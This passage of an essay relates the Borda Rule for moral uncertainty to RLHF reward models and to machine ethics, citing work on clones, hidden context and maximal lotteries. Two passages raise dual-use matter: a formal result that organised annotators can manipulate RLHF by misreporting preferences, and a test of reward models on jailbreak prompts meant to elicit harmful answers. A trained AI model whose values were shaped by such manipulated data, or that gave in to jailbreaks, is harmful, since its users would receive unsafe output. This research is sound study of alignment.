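The Borda Rule is as vulnerable to clones as the Borda count. In an example the book credits to the philosopher Graham Oddie, Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing (A), flick a switch that diverts the train so that it kills one person (B), or push a large man into its path (C). She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks B > C > A, 30 per cent in a simple Kantian theory, which ranks A > B = C, and 30 per cent in a sophisticated one, which ranks A > B > C.

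With three options, B wins. But suppose Sophie can move the switch either left or right, and she counts these as two options that every theory ranks equally. Then doing nothing wins.

| Version | A: do nothing | B: flick the switch | C: push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 40 | 50 | −90 |
| Two ways to flick the switch | 60 | 50 each | −160 |
| Three options, each of size 1/3 | 13⅓ | 16⅔ | −30 |
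| Sizes of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 | 11 | −2 | −40.5 |

The book solves this with a measure, which gives every option a size, and the sizes add up to 1. An option's score on a theory becomes the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above. If each of Sophie's three options has size 1/3, B wins again. Splitting B also splits its size, say into two sixths, so every score stays the same. A measure also allows for infinitely many options, because sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum.

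However, someone has to choose the sizes. With these credences, B beats A only if C, pushing the man, has a size of more than 2/7, however the rest is divided between A and B. Whether Sophie should flick the switch or do nothing therefore depends on the size of an option that scores far below both. In 2019 Tarsney objected that there may be no natural way to set the sizes without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. For example, if size reflected the number of different bodily movements that would carry out an option, a narrower footbridge could reduce C's size and make it wrong to flick the switch.

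A measure also doesn't help when someone adds a new option just like an old one, instead of dividing the old one. If the railway installs a second switch and all four options have equal sizes, the size of C falls from 1/3 to 1/4, which is below 2/7, and doing nothing wins again. Gustafsson (2022) raises this problem for a related method from the same book in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He also reports a suggestion by MacAskill and others that the sizes should come from a person's credences over possible options before any evidence, but he finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on those credences.

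The weights could also come from the rankings themselves. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) still adds up an option's head-to-head votes, but lets the weight of each comparison depend on the voters' preferences. This avoids a separate judgment about size, though it gives up the fixed weights that make the Borda Rule simple.

### Removing a loser

The Borda Rule also violates contraction consistency, the condition that removing options that were not chosen should not change the choice. For example, a manager, Jason, has three applicants for a job. He has 30 per cent credence in a theory that ranks them A > B > C, 30 per cent in one that ranks them B > C > A and 40 per cent in one that ranks them C > A > B. The Borda scores are 100 for A, 90 for B and 110 for C, so he should hire C. If A then withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40, so he should hire B, who had come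 last.

MacAskill and his co-authors consider a "broad" version of the rule, which would score each option against every conceivable option, so that withdrawing one would not change the scores of the others. They tentatively reject it because nobody could work out the scores.

They also reply to two reasons for wanting contraction consistency. One is that someone who violates it may be exploited through a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together leave the person worse off. They cite work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that disputes this, though Gustafsson thinks Ahmed's argument fails if the person looks even a little way ahead. The other reason is insincere voting. If the theory that ranks A > B > C were misreported as ranking B > A > C, the scores would become 70, 120 and 110, and B would win instead of C, which that theory ranks last. But theories aren't agents and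 can't misreport their own rankings, and a decision-maker who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only herself.

This removes the problem of burying, one of the most serious practical objections to the Borda count. It doesn't solve the problem of clones, because Sophie can describe every theory accurately and still change the result by counting the switch as two options.

Jason's case is not a reason to prefer a Condorcet method either. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so whichever applicant a method picks, one of the others beats that applicant. If the third applicant withdraws, any method that follows the majority when there are two options must switch its choice, which violates contraction consistency. Such a method can avoid the violation only by declining to pick one applicant from the three.

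Tarsney's alternative is the McKelvey uncovered set, named after the political scientist Richard McKelvey. Ties aside, one option covers another if it beats that option head to head and also beats every option that the other one beats. An option is permissible if no other option covers it, so more than one option may be permissible.

In Julia's case this leaves only the retrial. In Sophie's case it leaves only doing nothing, which beats each alternative by 60 to 40, whether there is one way to flick the switch or two. Adding a copy of an option makes no difference, because the copy beats and loses to the same options as the original. Jane's permissible options are A, B and D before she hears the new arguments and A, C and D afterwards. Becoming more confident in T5 therefore replaces B with C, the option T5 ranks highest, which is a better outcome than under Simpson–Kramer.

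But the method allows Jason to hire anyone, even though his credences favour C, and it would do the same if they were 34, 33 and 33 per cent. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) suggests that relying on majorities between pairs may lead to "informational impoverishment", while the Borda approach has severe reliability problems. Jason's case illustrates the first problem and Sophie's the second.

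### When theories do supply sizes

Suppose two theories are equally likely. One gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 90 and 100, in units that we cannot compare. The Borda Rule produces a three-way tie, although B is nearly as good as the best option on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues don't use the rule here because it ignores how large the differences between options are within each theory.

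The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every theory. The book objects that this gives too much influence to theories that sort almost all options into two groups. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarian theory whose worst case is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If we fix the scales across all possible decisions, a single lie becomes as bad on the first theory as that worst case is on the second, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

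Variance voting instead gives every theory the same variance, the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and then chooses the option with the highest expected value. In the example with A, B and C, it picks B. The book defends it as the way to give equally likely theories equal influence. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision, and a theory's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, measures how far it is from valuing them equally.

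Most people will have some credence in theories of both kinds. The book tentatively suggests rescaling the Borda scores of merely ordinal theories to the same variance too, then averaging over all the theories. This is an advantage over Condorcet methods, which provide no scores to average. But the rescaling changes how ties count, which affects Sophie's original case. The simple Kantian theory, which ties B and C, has scores of 2, −1 and −1 and a variance of 2, while the other two theories have a variance of 8/3. Equalising the variances raises the simple Kantian scores by about 15 per cent. With only three options of equal size, A then beats B by 49.3 to 45.4, reversing the verdict that the book's measure was supposed to protect.

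Tarsney takes the rescaling as further proof that the method treats ordinal theories as if they measured how much better one option is than another, since a ranking has no variance. The authors reply that the rescaled scores are a device for reaching a decision and don't represent choiceworthiness. That is consistent, but it gives the scores no meaning we could use to judge whether 49.3 to 45.4 is the right result.

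Gustafsson, who had earlier defended following one's favourite theory, raises an objection that applies to that approach, the Borda Rule and variance voting. Suppose someone has 50 per cent credence in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60 per cent, though she doesn't know which. She will then choose between x and y. Option y is worth 4 on both theories, while x is worth 5 on whichever theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

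With only two options, all three methods select the one ranked higher by the theory in which she has more credence, so she will choose x whichever theory the argument supports. If the first theory is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the argument will support it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, while always choosing y would give her 4. The same is true of the second theory, so her plan is worse than always choosing y on every theory she takes seriously. The objection does not need a common unit of value, because each comparison is within a single theory.

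Gustafsson argues that no method can avoid this without either comparing theories or letting options that are no longer available affect the choice. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer another method that doesn't compare theories. It is also less clearly a problem for the Borda Rule in its intended use, because the example relies on expected values, which a merely ordinal theory doesn't have.

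### A parliament instead of a ballot

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament whose delegates represent the interests of each theory, in numbers proportional to one's credence in it. On their view, the right choice is whatever this parliament would decide. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 35 per cent of the votes has a 35 per cent chance of winning.

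If Julia's delegates all voted for their favourites, the result would be a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of a guilty verdict, 34 per cent of a retrial and 31 per cent of an acquittal. Those who want a conviction and those who want an acquittal might both prefer a certain retrial to that lottery, and agree to vote for it. The parliament would then reach the same answer as the Borda Rule by bargaining, without assuming equal steps between ranks. Delegates could also trade across decisions, giving way on one in return for support on another that matters more to their theory.

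But whether the delegates would accept the retrial depends on how each theory ranks getting its second-best option for certain against a gamble between its best and its worst. A theory that ranks only the three verdicts doesn't settle this. The Borda Rule gives Julia an answer from those rankings alone, whereas the parliament's delegates need more information from the theories before they can bargain.

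## Does AI training combine people's preferences by Borda count?

MacAskill chose the Borda Rule deliberately, but AI developers arrived at something close to the Borda count without meaning to, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Even if the annotators disagree, each answer gets a single score, and under idealised conditions these scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

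### From pairwise choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), then

probability that an annotator prefers a to b = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

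Fitting a reward model this way treats disagreement as random noise around one set of scores that everyone shares. But annotators also differ in their tastes, their incomes and how they read the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences "hidden context" because they affect people's choices but are not among the reward model's inputs. They proved that the fitted scores then rank the answers by average win rate, which is the share of annotators who prefer an answer to another one, averaged over all the answers. An answer's average win rate is its Borda score on a different scale.

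Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Raising a's score improves the fit as long as the model predicts fewer wins for a than a really gets, and worsens it once the model predicts too many. At the best fit, the two must be equal:

a's average win rate = the average, over all answers c, of 1 / (1 + e^(r(c) − r(a))).

Each answer counts as half a win against itself. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate always has a higher score. The equation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues explained what it means when annotators really disagree.

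*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with the ballots of the five-voter case, using colours as the options. Three people rank blue > red > green and two rank red > green > blue, so red wins the Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these preferences gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

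| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model's predictions for red average 70 per cent, as they should, but it predicts the wrong winner between red and blue.

The next stage of training can turn this small lead into a large one. The standard version rewards the language model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. In the optimal model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the original model names each colour a third of the time, the optimal one names red 51 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent when β is 10.

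Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and 2,048 simulated choices. After RLHF, the model almost always answered red, although three of the five people put blue first. When the researchers dropped green from the options, it almost always answered blue.

### How far do the conditions hold?

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Halpern and colleagues show that the pairs need not be drawn uniformly. If some answers come up more often than others, the scores follow each answer's average win rate against the answers that come up. The result is still a Borda count, but one that gives more weight to comparisons with common answers.

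The other two conditions fail in more important ways. Developers often generate a new pair of answers for each comparison, so an answer may appear only once, and nobody observes its average win rate. The reward model has to estimate it from similar answers, using the same parameters for every prompt. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and others proved in 2024 that a reward model with too few adjustable parameters can score b above a even when every annotator prefers a. This happens because changing a parameter to get that pair right would make the fit worse on many other pairs. The Borda count always ranks a above b when everyone prefers a, so training does worse than the Borda count in these cases.

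The way developers record disagreement also matters. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce several annotators' judgements of a pair to a majority verdict before fitting the model. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. Under this rule, blue would beat red. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF respects Condorcet winners if a single annotator labels each pair. This makes sense because one label decides each contest, but the "majority" is then one person.

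Reward models of this kind are still a standard tool in 2026, but they are not the only source of training signals. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so there are no votes to combine. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. But its usual form fits the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it has the same problem. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers choose annotators and combine their judgements in very different ways, often without fully explaining why. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which voting rule a particular chatbot's training most resembles.

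### What the reward model inherits

The Borda count is vulnerable to clones, so the choice of answers to compare can change which one scores highest. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested this with the request "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and then to simulate three types of annotator. The first type, 40 per cent of the population, preferred romance, then art, then food. The second, 30 per cent, preferred food, then romance, then art. The third, also 30 per cent, preferred art, then food, then romance.

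The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons, and then another 1,000 with "restaurants" as a fourth topic. They trained small neural networks on each set and averaged the results over 20 runs. Romance had the highest average score among the original three topics, but art had the highest when restaurants were included. The Borda scores for 100 such annotators predict this reversal, assuming the annotators are indifferent between food and restaurants.

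| Topics | Romance | Art | Food | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 110 | 100 | 90 | – |
| Four | 150 | 170 | 140 | 140 |

Art gains most from the extra topic because 70 per cent of the annotators rank art above anything about eating, while only 40 per cent rank romance above those topics.

Procaccia and colleagues propose to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies then share one answer's weight. With this correction, adding restaurants hardly changed the scores. The correction is much like the measure that MacAskill and colleagues use for Sophie's switch, and it has the same weakness, which is that someone has to decide what the space is and how to measure distance in it. Procaccia and colleagues also caution that their example doesn't show how common such near-copies are in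 real training data.

Another problem is that comparisons don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. A minority badly need that information, but the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out.

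No other way of processing the comparisons can reliably fix this. Suppose annotators split evenly between a and b. Compared with a, b might be worth 3 more to its supporters and 1 less to its opponents, or it might be worth 1 more to its supporters and 3 less to its opponents. The data are the same in both cases, but b is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

Maskin's inference from rankings to strengths of preference can also fail. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value answer b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values answer c at 2. Answer a has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But b beats c by 90 to 10, so b wins the Borda count by 130 to 120.

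Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as the two people who put red first would if they were burying blue. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) includes a formal result that RLHF with anonymous annotators can be manipulated. One paid annotator among hundreds, who sees pairs chosen at random, probably has little influence and little reason to lie. An organised group of users rating a public chatbot's answers would have more of both.

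### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of scores for each answer, to show where people disagree. One version of their method learns an average and a variance, and another learns the probabilities of ten possible scores. Developers can then be cautious by judging each answer by the score it has only a 1 per cent chance of falling below.

They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The type of prompt revealed which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and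 how often it agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, used cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
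| Ten possible scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than the standard model until the researchers used them cautiously. Caution suited this test because the harmful answers were the ones on which the two standards disagreed. Caution is less clearly right when people merely have different tastes, because it penalises any answer that some of them dislike. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots on them.

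The distributions are more convincing as a warning sign. In the average-and-variance version, differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores with helpfulness judgements alone and 77 per cent with harmlessness judgements alone, but only 53 per cent with the two mixed. Developers could use a low figure to detect an unrecorded conflict in their data.

### Lotteries as a rival

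Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the Borda count with maximal lotteries, which give each option a probability of being chosen. If we draw one option from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, a random voter will prefer the first at least half the time, counting ties as half a win. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, so blue wins whether or not green is available.

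The Paris example has no Condorcet winner, because romance beats art and art beats food, each by 70 to 30, while food beats romance by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery chooses romance 40 per cent of the time, art 20 per cent and food 40 per cent. If an exact copy of food is added, the two share food's 40 per cent and leave the other chances unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery, no matter how close they are.

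Developers can approximate a maximal lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer to those of a competing model. In the colour experiments, a method of this kind answered blue whether or not green was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on a single colour. These experiments had one question and at most three possible answers, so they confirm the theory but don't show how well the method works in open-ended conversation.

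A stronger argument concerns the worst case. Gölz and colleagues, whose results Halpern and colleagues report, compare the average value people would get from the best answer with what they get from each method. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how closely choices track values. For large η, the best answer can be worth about η/2 times what a maximal lottery delivers, and no method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller ratio. In the worst case, the best answer is worth at least about η times as much as the Borda winner.

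But worst cases may be rare, and Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a result that favours the Borda count. If people's departures from the average value of each answer are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value. They also show that the Borda count is the only positional rule that can be calculated from pairwise shares alone, although two non-positional rules, the Copeland rule and maximal lotteries, can be too.

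Red may not be the wrong answer in the colour example, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which critics see as a bias towards bland answers. For a chatbot that gives everybody the same answer, a compromise may be better than the favourite of a narrow majority. But red leads blue because green is also an option, and that is a good reason to prefer red only if green is a serious option rather than one that happened to be in the data.

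### Moral theories inside a machine

RLHF combines people's preferences. A machine could instead follow MacAskill's proposal and combine moral theories, weighting each by how likely it is to be true, which may differ from how popular it is. Annotators can also misrepresent their preferences, a problem that doesn't arise with theories.

In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) mix the two approaches. They used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failing brakes should hit, and kept the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas. They then measured how often each person's choices fitted each of six principles, such as saving the most human lives or protecting pedestrians who cross legally. They treated these figures as credences and used them to divide the 100 seats of an imaginary parliament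 among the principles. For each dilemma, every member gave each of the two options 1, 0 or −1 points.

The researchers compared this Borda parliament with a majority vote and with following the most popular principle, counting how many of the six principles each method respected or violated. The parliament seemed to do better on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas, and the researchers do not claim a meaningful advantage. The test could not have shown much about the Borda count, because each dilemma had only two options. With no third option to rank between them, the method is just a majority vote in which members can abstain. Treating survey answers as credences also assumes that the more people act on a principle, the more likely it is to be true.

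Other systems combine moral theories without using Borda scores. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Ecoffet and Lehman, which assigns each theory a credence and learns how to distribute its limited votes over a series of decisions. The votes can therefore reflect how much each decision matters according to a theory, which a Borda ballot cannot show.

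All these methods give a theory the same weight for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that this is a mistake. Their example is a firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many others may need. The robot's forecast about the insulin is unreliable, so they would give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient. They show that such adjustments can make a machine choose x over y even when every theory prefers y. They accept this result, which the Borda Rule never produces because its weights are fixed.
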